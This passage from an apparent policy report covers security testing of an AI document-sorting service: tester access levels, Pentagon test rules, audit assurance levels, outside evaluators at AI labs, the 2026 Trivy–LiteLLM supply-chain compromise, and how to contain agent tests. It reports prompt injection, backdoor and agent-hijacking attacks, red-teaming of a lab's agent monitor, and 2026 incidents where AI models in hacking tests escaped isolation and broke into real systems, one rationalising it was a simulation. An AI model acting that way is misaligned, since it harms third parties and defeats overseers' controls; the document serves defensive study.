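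The Pentagon introduced the idea to military leaders in a 2022 memorandum. Nearly four years later, FedTech's *Department of Defense Seeks Speedy Software Development for Maximum Readiness* (2025) reported much progress but also much work remaining. The DoD CIO has since presented a wider set of rules intended to replace "snapshot in time" assessments with automated, continuous risk management. According to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*, CIO Kirsten Davies said the overhaul was still in progress.

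Critics doubt that it has solved the problem. In *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) argues that authorisation remains a major obstacle despite more than a decade of reforms. She thinks the reforms have changed little in the first half of the process, which delays new commercial suppliers most. An authorisation covers particular people, processes and technology for a particular mission, so another agency using the same software for a different purpose would need its own. The Army's list supports part of her argument, since continuous authorisation there requires an existing authorisation and so cannot speed up the first one.

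Carroll found no reliable baseline for how long authorisations take, and she warns that published estimates, including the 6 to 36 months, use different start and end points. Her case rests on documents and practitioners' experience, so it is good evidence that delays persist but cannot show how much time continuous authorisation has saved. Slow approval is itself a security risk, and she quotes a former intelligence officer who saw critical fixes go unused while awaiting approval.

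She would go further than current policy. Once a system meets the most important security requirements, she wants programmes to stop treating the rest as a checklist and pay for continuous attacks by AI agents. She acknowledges that this would gather information about weaknesses in one place, where an adversary could steal it, and that staff might trust the agents too much. Agents' trouble with chains is another reason for caution. A dashboard could show that the document-sorting service had passed every automated attack while a clerk was giving an attacker a login code over the phone.

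## The access that each kind of test needs

A red team can post a hostile letter to the agency without permission, but it needs access to look for a backdoor in the model's weights or find out who can change the registry. The contractor, the licensor and the cloud company control the systems that hold this information, so testers need access from them. The conclusions testers can draw depend heavily on how much access they get.

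### Five levels of access

With query access, testers can send inputs to a system and see only its outputs. For the document-sorting service, they submit letters and see how each one is ranked. Some interfaces also return the model's probabilities, which show how close a failed attack came to succeeding. If the model gave a routine letter a 45% chance of being urgent, the attack nearly worked, but the final ranking would not show this.

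Model access lets testers inspect the weights and internal computations, calculate gradients and train copies of the model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also describes an arrangement in which testers can run any program on the model but cannot copy its weights. This arrangement permits nearly all the same tests.

Access to data and documents covers the training data, records of where it came from, the source code, the training settings and the contractor's own test reports. With read access to the pipeline, testers can see how the systems are set up today, which may differ from what the documents describe. For example, they can look up which model each server has loaded and which accounts can write to the registry.

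Testers who have permission to run tests inside the pipeline can make changes to it. For example, they could submit an unsigned model file to the registry and see whether the release gate rejects it.

A tester with one of these kinds of access may lack the others. For example, a tester may have the weights without knowing who wrote the training examples, or may have read every document without ever having sent the model a letter. The agency should therefore ask for each kind of access by name, because a contractor could take "full access" to mean only some of them.

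### The least access for each test

The table gives the least access that makes each test possible. The rows on the model and its data largely follow Casper and colleagues.

| Test | Least access | What testers cannot conclude with less |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and reworded letters | Query access | How often attacks work; documents only describe the defences |
| Attacks guided by the model's probabilities | Query access that includes probabilities | How close a failed attack came |
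| Attacks guided by gradients | Model access | Whether the model resists the strongest known attacks |
| Further training to bring out suppressed behaviour | Model access | Whether earlier training removed the behaviour or only hid it |
| Backdoor scans of weights and internal computations | Model access | Whether a model that behaves normally contains traces of a backdoor |
| Search for poisoned examples | Training data and records of its origin | Whether anyone tampered with the data, and which examples caused a fault |
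| Repeat of the contractor's own tests | Test data, settings and reports, plus query access | Whether the contractor reported only its best results |
| Check that the deployed model is the tested one | Read access to the pipeline | Whether two models that gave the same answers are the same model |
| Check of what each account can do | Read access to the pipeline | How far an intruder could get with a stolen account |
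| Forged model file sent to the release gate | Permission to run tests inside the pipeline | Whether the gate works; its settings only show that a rule exists |
| Simulated tampering with labels or the registry | Permission to run tests inside the pipeline | Whether the alarms work and staff respond |

Testers can measure prompt injection with query access alone, but they cannot use it to confirm that the model they attacked is the one now ranking the agency's post. Suppose the contractor replaces the tested model with one that ranks one letter in 1,000 differently. If the testers send the same 500 letters to both models, and each model always ranks the same letter the same way, they have only a 39% chance of seeing any difference (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). If the replacement differs only when a backdoor's trigger appears, they will almost certainly see no difference.

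With read access to the pipeline, testers can compare the hash of the model on the server with the hash in the test report. The check takes seconds, but it relies on the server to report the right hash. It therefore protects against mistakes and most intruders, but not against a contractor who has altered the server to deceive testers.

### What the Pentagon's manual gives testers

Many methods for testing AI assume that the people testing a model also built it. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) notes that these methods often do not suit the US Department of Defense (DoD), where one organisation develops a system and another tests it. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets rules for testers' access to systems that another organisation developed. It covers operational testing and live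 fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how well its weapons work.

The program manager, who runs the purchase, must ensure that testers have access to the training data, its metadata (such as where and when it was collected) and the model's technical specifications. The manager must also work with the developer to give the group that plans the tests the relevant datasets and trained models, along with the necessary data rights.

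The testers then help the program manager shape the contracts. The manual lists the access they should seek:

- the developer's configuration-management network, which keeps track of versions of code, data and settings, and the developer's computing environment
- the training and validation datasets
- the models, including their architecture and trained weights
- the training methods, including the settings that the developer chose
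- documents on safety and on the reliability of the software and hardware
- software emulations of the system and descriptions of its interfaces.

Testers need enough detail to evaluate the developer's own performance results. The manual's list covers everything up to read access to the pipeline, but only as items for testers to raise during contract planning, so the developer does not have to open its network until a contract requires it. The manual also does not specify whether testers may change anything on that network, and without that permission they cannot send a forged model to the release gate.

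Testers have a good argument for asking for this access, because the manual requires live fire tests of AI systems to include data poisoning, evasion, extraction (getting information out of a system) and interrogation (questioning it). A tester who has never seen the training data can do little about data poisoning.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test methods for it are the most mature. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. If the Pentagon bought the document-sorting service, the manual would probably not apply, because the service uses a language model. The department planned to update the manual once test methods for the excluded types had matured, but it does not appear to have released a revised version.

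The planned Appendix M of the Pentagon's guidebook on cyber developmental testing might have filled this gap, but no public copy seems to be available. A programme that buys a language model therefore has no clear public Pentagon rule on how much access its testers should get, but it can copy the list from Manual 5000.101 into its contract.

### Why developers never see the independent test set

Manual 5000.101 distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

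- Training datasets teach the model. Testers may study them but may not use them to judge how well the system performs in operation.
- Validation datasets come from the same population as the training data. Developers use them to check how well the model is learning and to adjust the training settings.
- Test datasets measure what the finished model can and cannot do. Developers and testers share them so that both evaluate the model in the same way.
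- Independent test datasets have no examples in common with the other three, and testers do not share them with developers.

Developers may overfit a model to any data they can see, even if they don't intend to cheat. Suppose the agency has a set of 1,000 letters and 400 of them end up in the training data. The model ranks all 400 correctly because it has memorised them, and it ranks 90% of the other 600 correctly. Its score is 94%, so the agency expects it to misrank 6% of new letters when the true figure is 10%.

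The independent set must also be harder than the shared one. The manual requires it to represent real operations, allow for false or erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike those in the training data. For the document-sorting service, it might contain letters from an archive that the contractor has never received, badly scanned pages, a form the agency plans to introduce next year, and hostile letters from the red team. Under the manual, the set should grow over time. The manual also directs the program manager to appoint a trusted agent, together with the testers, to help build and maintain the test data.

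Query access can undermine this secrecy. If the contractor runs the model, every letter the testers send passes through the contractor's computers and may end up in its logs. An engineer could find the letters there and train the next version on them. The agency could use new letters for each release, but at 500 per release it would need 13,000 a year, and someone would have to decide the correct rank of each one. Running the model on a computer that the contractor cannot observe would be cheaper. A test that needs only query access may therefore require a copy of the model if the agency wants to reuse the letters.

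### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they tend to miss backdoors and other failures that depend on unusual inputs.

Queries also test all the parts of a system together. Suppose the contractor places a filter in front of the model to remove suspicious letters, and 299 attacks fail. The testers cannot tell whether the model resisted the attacks or the filter caught them. If the filter caught them all, the model may have no resistance, and any attack worded to get past the filter could succeed.

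With model access, testers can use gradients to search for attacks instead of guessing. They can also alter the model's internal computations directly, which Casper and colleagues call a latent space attack. This makes some failures easier to find because the model represents ideas internally in a more general form than individual words. If the model stays reliable under these alterations, testers have better grounds for trusting it on untried inputs.

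Internal computations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Testers with query access can only collect examples of answers that aren't tailored, whereas those with model access can train a probe, like those that detect active backdoors, to identify the user's politics from the model's internal computations. If the probe fails, the model probably isn't using that information, although a poor probe might miss it. The agency could use the same method to look for bias against complaints about one company.

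Data and documents help testers choose what to attack. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped the CAISI team understand how the system was built. The team found two new vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The case does not show how much the early access contributed, because no second team attacked the product without it.

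Casper and colleagues' argument has a similar weakness. They draw on extensive research on individual methods, but they did not compare the results of several teams given different levels of access to the same model. They also acknowledge that some query-only attacks are competitive against language models. The case for model access is strongest for backdoors and suppressed behaviour, where queries have an obvious limit, and weaker for ordinary prompt injection.

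### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a scale of four assurance levels for outside audits of companies that build the most capable models. For each level, they state how much an auditor may see and what the auditor could still miss.

| Level | Typical access and length | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents; a few weeks to a few months | Differences between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment |
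| 2, moderate | Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, and interviews; months at least | Problems in the parts that auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Full access to models and training data, and authority to examine any process; several years | Deception that has compromised the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Checks built into the hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams; continuous | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

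At level 1, auditors largely have to take the company's word that the deployed model is the one they examined. They start to check this at level 2. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all companies near the frontier and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now but suggest that both might become feasible during 2027 if investment starts soon.

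The scale would help the agency understand an audit report from its contractor, because a finding that "the service resists prompt injection" means much less at level 1 than at level 2. But the scale is hard to apply to a service that changes every fortnight, because the contractor would replace the version under test before even a three-week audit ended. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and to lapse when any of them changes materially.

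Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from more and deeper audits. Their scale is still useful because they state plainly what each level cannot detect.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to model access is that the weights could be stolen. Data and documents are sensitive too, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an intruder. Tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported incidents at two outside testing partners in which its models exceeded the intended limits of an evaluation.

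Companies also worry about trade secrets, particularly when the same testers work for their competitors. Casper and colleagues reply that a company's own employees already know these secrets and that competitors regularly try to hire them. Confidentiality agreements can bind testers as they bind staff. But Casper and colleagues are less sure that companies could make outsiders follow the rules as reliably as employees without further legal backing.

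Deeper access also costs more. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. At the level 1 price, auditing the document-sorting service every quarter would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year. The estimates are very uncertain, and because they concern much larger companies, the agency's cost would probably be lower. The agency could save money by paying for model access only when the base model changes and relying on queries for most releases.

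Another objection is that outside attackers usually have only query access, so testers should work under the same conditions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the related argument that query access gives direct evidence of how the system behaves in use, works with any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. But the paper treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when testers need more.

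The objection is reasonable for most people who write to the agency, but an attacker who has planted a backdoor already knows the trigger and can use it with one letter, while testers would have to guess it. Testers also have only a few days for each release, while an attacker can take months. Model access makes up for some of that difference in time.

Some attackers also have more than query access. An attacker who steals an engineer's account can get the model and the data, as the IBM team showed on commercial platforms. If the contractor's base model has public weights, anyone can develop attacks on a copy and then send them to the agency. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from work on open models.

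Most of the remaining dispute is about how to give deep access without losing control of the model. There are three main options:

- **A secure room:** Testers visit the contractor and work on a computer that holds the model but has no outside connection. They can change their plans as they learn, but the visits take time and money. Nuclear inspectors work on site in a similar way, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them.
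- **A mock model:** The contractor gives testers a stand-in with the same structure but no secrets. They write and debug their tests on it, and then the contractor runs the tests on the real model and returns the results. The weights stay where they are, but testers cannot easily follow up a surprising result.
- **An observed test:** The contractor's engineers run the test while testers watch, check the model's hash and keep a copy of the output. This needs the least new equipment, and the Pentagon already requires the government at least to observe its contractors' security tests. The engineers see every input, though, so the testers cannot use the independent test set again.

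For the document-sorting service, an observed test would be enough to check that the release gate rejects a forged model. A backdoor search is better suited to a secure room, because each clue affects where the testers look next. Technical ways of hiding the model and the tests from each other have been tried less. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used protected areas inside a processor, but it covered only small systems that were not in real use.

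The contractor can only give testers access that it has itself, so none of these options will let them scan a base model if the licensor keeps that model's weights.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had used more than queries and a few documents. By October 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was using unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees to review one of Anthropic's risk reports.

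Documents alone can show that a company's argument is weak. METR (2026) found that the section on AI that carries out AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to be strong evidence about the overall risk. But reviewers who see only what a company sends them may not know what is missing.

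On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then made the same promise. According to thezvi's November 2026 commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, both men pledged to give evaluators access like an employee's.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that evaluators may see material including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate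 versions of models, depending on their task. METR's terms at Anthropic differ considerably from Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, for agreed models, periods and questions |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it considers too sensitive for security or commercial reasons, or too difficult to provide |
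| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names |
| Publication | No company veto; Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may dispute them publicly | Independent conclusions; OpenAI may limit the evidence that Apollo publishes, but not simply because it is unfavourable |

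Anthropic withholds the model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The METR team is also not allowed to share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose their own examiners.

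Anthropic's other partners get less access than METR, which is in the highest of the three tiers that CNA describes. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's terms have drawn more criticism. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because Apollo has much narrower access than an employee. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that limits on published evidence could make Apollo's conclusions hard for others to check. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first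 step towards broader access, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

There are few results so far. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but did not say in its announcements whether the team inside the company had produced them. The clearest evidence for letting outsiders test internal systems comes from a separate project at OpenAI. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which would have been very hard to find by sending questions to a public chatbot.

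These projects mostly examine whether models misbehave and whether the companies would notice, so they do not replace security tests of a particular product. Their terms would also need changing for the document-sorting service, which learns from its customer's letters. A ban on seeing customer data does little harm to a study of how a model reasons, but it would stop testers from checking those letters for poisoned examples.

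## Keeping testers and their tools from becoming a way in

An account that lets a tester see who can write to the model registry would be just as useful to a thief. Automated tools create the same risk, because a scanner running inside the pipeline can read whatever the pipeline can, including the keys for publishing a release, unless the contractor prevents it. Mandiant's *Proactive Defense* (2026), guidance from Google's incident-response team, warns that attackers target security scanners because of these privileges.

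Elastic, which sells security monitoring, describes a typical deployment job in a pipeline as having access at once to cloud credentials, two kinds of publishing password and a token that can change the source code. Any tool that runs in the same environment as that job may be able to copy them.

### From Trivy to KICS and LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers used a compromised scanner, Trivy, to reach the maker of a second scanner and a piece of AI software. Trivy is a free tool from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it on GitHub, a site where developers store code and run pipelines, using ready-made pipeline steps called GitHub Actions.

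The attack began in late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub and stole a privileged token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The maintainers disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but they did not cancel all the old ones at once. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634*, which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, says the replacement took a few days. During that time, an attacker with a token that still worked could have stolen the new credentials.

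On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and tampered with existing versions of two Trivy Actions. A version tag on GitHub is a label that anyone with the right permission can move to different code. The attackers moved nearly all the tags and copied the authors, dates and messages of the original changes, so the history looked normal at a glance. Pipelines that had used the same tag for years then ran the new code. This code stole passwords and keys before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

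One victim was Checkmarx, which makes KICS, a scanner for files that define how servers and cloud services are set up. Checkmarx (2026) reported in its first advisory that on 23 March attackers published malicious versions of the KICS GitHub Action, a second Action called AST, and two code editor extensions. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, found that the attackers had compromised all 91 tags of the AST Action, many more than earlier reports had suggested. According to Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised*, the KICS Action was taken down shortly after a user reported the problem.

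LiteLLM followed on 24 March. It is a gateway through which programs send requests to language models from different companies, and its own pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they believe a compromised copy of Trivy read the credentials LiteLLM used to publish releases. Early evidence in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that the attackers then uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the public store for Python packages. The uploads bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, so its release tests could not stop them.

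| Date in 2026 | Malicious item | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours |
| 19 March | All 7 tags of the setup-trivy Action | About 4 hours |
| 19–20 March | 76 of 77 tags of the trivy-action Action | About 12 hours |
| 22–23 March | Trivy container images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | About 10 hours |
| 23 March | Checkmarx extensions ast-results 2.53.0 and cx-dev-assist 1.7.0 | About 13 hours |
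| 23 March | KICS and AST Actions | About 4 hours |
| 24 March | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | About 40 minutes |
| 22 April | KICS container images | 28 minutes |
| 9–10 May | Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins, a pipeline program | About 31 hours |

The times come from the maintainers. Wiz gives a longer period for LiteLLM, nearly three hours, so anyone searching old logs should cover both.

The last two rows show how long stolen access can stay useful. In its June summary, Checkmarx (2026) traced the April images to credentials that had survived in a cache, and the May plugin to access gained in March. Someone also copied data from Checkmarx's code repositories on 30 March, and a criminal group published it on 25 April.

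The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the Trivy compromise to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 26 March. NVD's *CVE-2026-33634*, the US government's record of the case, gives 9 April as the deadline for action and also lists both LiteLLM versions. The maintainers give no total for stolen credentials. Checkmarx points out that the malicious code ran on its customers' machines, whose logs the company cannot see.

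### Which safeguard would have broken which link

LiteLLM's pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to use. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to an exact earlier version, the malicious one would not have run, and the attackers would have needed another way to get from Trivy to LiteLLM. Pinning also protected users of LiteLLM's official container, which pins its dependencies and never included the malicious packages.

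The pin should be a hash, because a tag can be moved to different code. Even a hash did not protect every pipeline, because versions of trivy-action from before 9 April 2025 called setup-trivy by tag. A pipeline pinned to one of those versions could still download a malicious copy of setup-trivy. The contractor therefore has to check what each pinned tool downloads. GitHub can also mark a release as "immutable", but Aqua Security saw that badge beside the malicious tags and advises users not to rely on it.

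Pinned tools still need updates, and an update could be malicious. LiteLLM now plans to wait before adopting new versions. Every new version in the table disappeared within 31 hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them all. It would not have helped with the moved tags, which looked like old versions. Waiting also fails against malicious code that nobody notices for weeks.

Short-lived credentials would have prevented the next step, from the theft at LiteLLM to the upload to PyPI. The last known malicious Trivy image was removed from Docker Hub, a public store for containers, about 33 hours before the LiteLLM packages appeared, so a publishing credential that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by then. The token the attackers took from Trivy in February might also have expired before they returned in March. Malicious code can still use a short-lived credential immediately.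 Trivy's experience also suggests that, after a break-in, the contractor should cancel every old credential before creating new ones.

The most direct protection for LiteLLM would have been to give the scanner its own runner, a computer that carries out pipeline jobs. All of LiteLLM's jobs shared one environment, so the scanner could read publishing keys it didn't need. On a runner without those keys, the same malicious version of Trivy could not have obtained them. LiteLLM has since begun to separate its pipeline into four isolated environments, for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing.

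Read-only access limits what a thief can do with a stolen account. The attackers needed write permission to push malicious code into Checkmarx's repositories. With only read permission, they could not have used KICS to spread the attack further, but they could still have copied the private code, as someone did on 30 March. Just reading the letters in the document-sorting service's training data would be a serious breach, so a scanner that checks code should have no access to them.

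The Trivy malware sent stolen secrets mainly to a web address that differed from Aqua Security's by two swapped letters. A runner that can contact only approved addresses would have blocked that connection. But if the connection failed and the malware found a suitable token, it created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the secrets there. Most pipelines that use GitHub have to allow traffic to it, so restricting outbound traffic works best on a runner that holds no such token.

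Logs could have revealed the thefts sooner, though they would not have prevented any of them. The scanner's report was useless as evidence because the real scan ran normally. Checkmarx also warns customers that scanning their code will not show whether the malicious Action ran, so they have to check the runner and network logs for unexpected connections. As with the live service's logs, the contractor should protect these logs from tampering by sending them to a separate account as the runner produces them.

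Requiring a second person to approve releases might have stopped the chain of attacks at its first step. On 19 March the attackers used an automated service account to start Trivy's release process, and no human had to confirm the release. A reviewer who compared the new code with the old could have noticed that it downloaded files from an unfamiliar address, though one who checked only the author and date could have missed it. The same rule in LiteLLM's pipeline would not have stopped a direct upload to PyPI, so the approval has to protect the publishing credential as well as the release job.

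### Tests that escaped

Attack tests can also do harm when the tools work as intended. In 2026, AI models taking part in hacking tests broke into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to it.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. They were running without their usual cyber safeguards for the test. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test where evaluators had deliberately given it internet access.

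A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar summarises Anthropic's answers to his questions. The earliest incident took place in April, and Anthropic discovered it about three months later. It began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, the model recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". An instruction to attack only simulated targets is therefore a weak barrier.

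OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in an internal security test in July got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

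Both companies changed their test environments and how they monitor them. OpenAI's technical report (2026) sets out tighter network and access controls, confined execution with several layers of protection, regular automated security tests of its own infrastructure, and a central process for handling incidents. OpenAI also found that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Anthropic added real-time monitoring and stronger isolation, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic also planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

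In a September follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misbehaviour this serious. Its audits now include a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, so testers can see whether a model acts outside the exercise's limits. These accounts come from the companies themselves, and it is too early to know how well the changes work.

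### How to contain a test

Suppose the agency runs an AI agent against a copy of the document-sorting service every week. The contractor should put that copy in a separate cloud account, with invented letters and passwords that work nowhere else. The copy should not be able to connect to the live service or send email. If the agent uses a commercial language model, its only outside connection should be to that model, through a gateway that blocks every other address. The gateway should hold the model's API key so that the agent has no access to it.

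The contractor should check the isolation before each test, because settings may have changed since the last one. A small program inside the test environment can try to contact an outside website, the live database and the contractor's office network. The agent starts only if all three attempts fail. The contractor should repeat the check during the test and stop the agent if any attempt succeeds.

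A second barrier is worth having even if the first seems reliable. If a barrier has a 1% chance of being open in any weekly test, the chance that it fails at least once in a year is about 41% (1 − 0.99⁵²). With two such barriers that fail independently, the chance that both are open in the same test at least once in a year is about 0.5%. The barriers are not independent if one administrator can open both by editing one file. The calculation also covers only accidental failures, and OpenAI's models actively got around their controls. The second barrier should therefore be of a different kind and outside the agent's reach, such as a network rule that the test account cannot change.

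Someone also has to watch the test, but an agent can do a lot in a few minutes, so an alarm should stop the test automatically if the agent tries to contact an address not on the approved list. A person can then decide whether to restart it. After the test, the contractor copies the results out through a folder whose contents are checked, then deletes the whole environment, including any attack programs the agent left there.

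### An access plan for the document-sorting service

A quarterly tester needs several kinds of access, but rarely all at the same time. The plan below gives each task its own account.

| Task | What the tester gets | What stays out of reach | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check accounts, settings and model hashes | Read-only view of the live pipeline | The passwords and keys themselves; the letters | After eight hours |
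| Look for poisoned examples and backdoors | Copies of the training data and fine-tuned weights on an offline computer in a secure room | Any way to take files out without a check | At the end of the week |
| Submit a forged model or altered labels | Permission to write to a test copy of the pipeline | The live registry and dataset | When the contractor deletes the copy |
| Run an AI agent | A test copy with invented letters | The live service and the open internet | After ten hours, or at the first alarm |
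| Carry out the realistic attack | A clerk's account and the right to send letters | Systems on an agreed list of forbidden targets | After two weeks, or when either side stops it |

Before the test, a named official at the agency and an engineer at the contractor approve the plan. Each account belongs to one person, works only from a computer that the contractor has checked, and requires a second form of identification. The tester asks for a credential when a task begins, and an engineer who is not on the test team approves the request. Every action goes into logs that the agency keeps and the tester can't change.

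For example, the tester might find that 14 accounts can write to the registry when only the release pipeline should. The read-only view is enough to prove this. The tester then uses the test copy to check whether the release gate would stop a forged file from one of those accounts. The copy may differ from the live system, so once a quarter one of the contractor's engineers also submits a harmless unsigned file to the live gate while the tester watches. A second engineer stands ready to remove the file if the gate accepts it.

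The realistic attack needs different rules because most of the staff must not know about it. Two people at the agency and one at the contractor know the dates and can stop the attack by phone at any hour. If the red team reaches real letters, it records that it could open them, copies none, and reports the weakness the same day. The contract should specify who pays if the attack damages the live service.

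When testing ends, the contractor cancels all the tester's credentials together. An engineer then tries each one, including any that a program may have cached, to make sure it no longer works. The agency encrypts the findings and stores them itself.

### What the safeguards cost

Some of these measures slow the tests down. If the approvals and the clean test environment take one day of each 15-day quarterly test, the red team loses about 7% of its time. Approving each day's tasks as a single list would reduce the delay, as long as the approver still reads it.

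Waiting to update a tool can also leave the service exposed. Suppose the maintainers of the library that reads PDF letters publish a security fix the day before a release. With a three-day wait, the fix misses that release and goes out two weeks later unless the contractor makes a special release. The contractor should allow an exception when attackers are already using the weakness, after two people have read the changes. They should be suspicious of urgency, because an attacker could easily describe a malicious version as an emergency fix.

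Recovering from a break-in can take more time than the precautions. LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions after the attack and released the next one six days later, on 30 March. For a contractor that releases every fortnight, a pause that long would take up nearly half a cycle, and the contractor would also have to replace credentials and check old releases.

Isolation also reduces what testers can find. They cannot use a test copy without outbound traffic to check whether stolen letters could leave the live network, and invented letters contain none of the poisoned examples that may be in the real data. The secure room and the realistic attack recover some of this coverage, but both are too slow to use at every release. For most of the year, the agency therefore relies on automated tests of a system slightly different from the one its clerks use.

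Not all of the measures involve this trade-off. A scanner that reads code doesn't need publishing keys, so moving it to a separate runner takes some setup work but loses no coverage. The contractor should do that first, and pin the scanner by its hash at the same time. Removing scanners would have protected LiteLLM from the malicious Trivy, but the project would then have needed another way to find known vulnerabilities.

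## How contracts limit testers' access

A buyer's testers may do only what the buyer's contract allows, and the supplier's own contracts limit what it can allow. Standard warned test teams about this in her 2025 slides: "If it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it!" In the access plan for the document-sorting service, testers get eight hours with a read-only view of the live pipeline and a week with the weights in a secure room. The contractor has to agree to both, and the model's licensor also has to agree to the week with the weights.

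Paying for a service gives the agency no general right to inspect it. Testers who go beyond their permission may be committing a crime. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and it has no general exception for well-intentioned testers.

### One test, several permissions

The agency has a contract only with the contractor. The contractor has separate contracts with the licensor and the cloud company, and it may have bought training examples from someone else. The agency is not a party to any of these agreements, so it usually cannot enforce or change them. Each company can refuse testers a different kind of access.

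| Company | What it controls | What it might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The pipeline, the registry, the fine-tuning data and the filing program | A view of the live pipeline; a forged model sent to the release gate |
| Model licensor | The base model | A copy of the weights for testers; study of the model's internal computations; hostile prompts |
| Cloud company | The machines, the network and the storage and login services | Attacks on those layers; tests that flood the network; its own logs |
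| Data suppliers | Examples that the contractor bought for training | Letting anyone outside the contractor read them |

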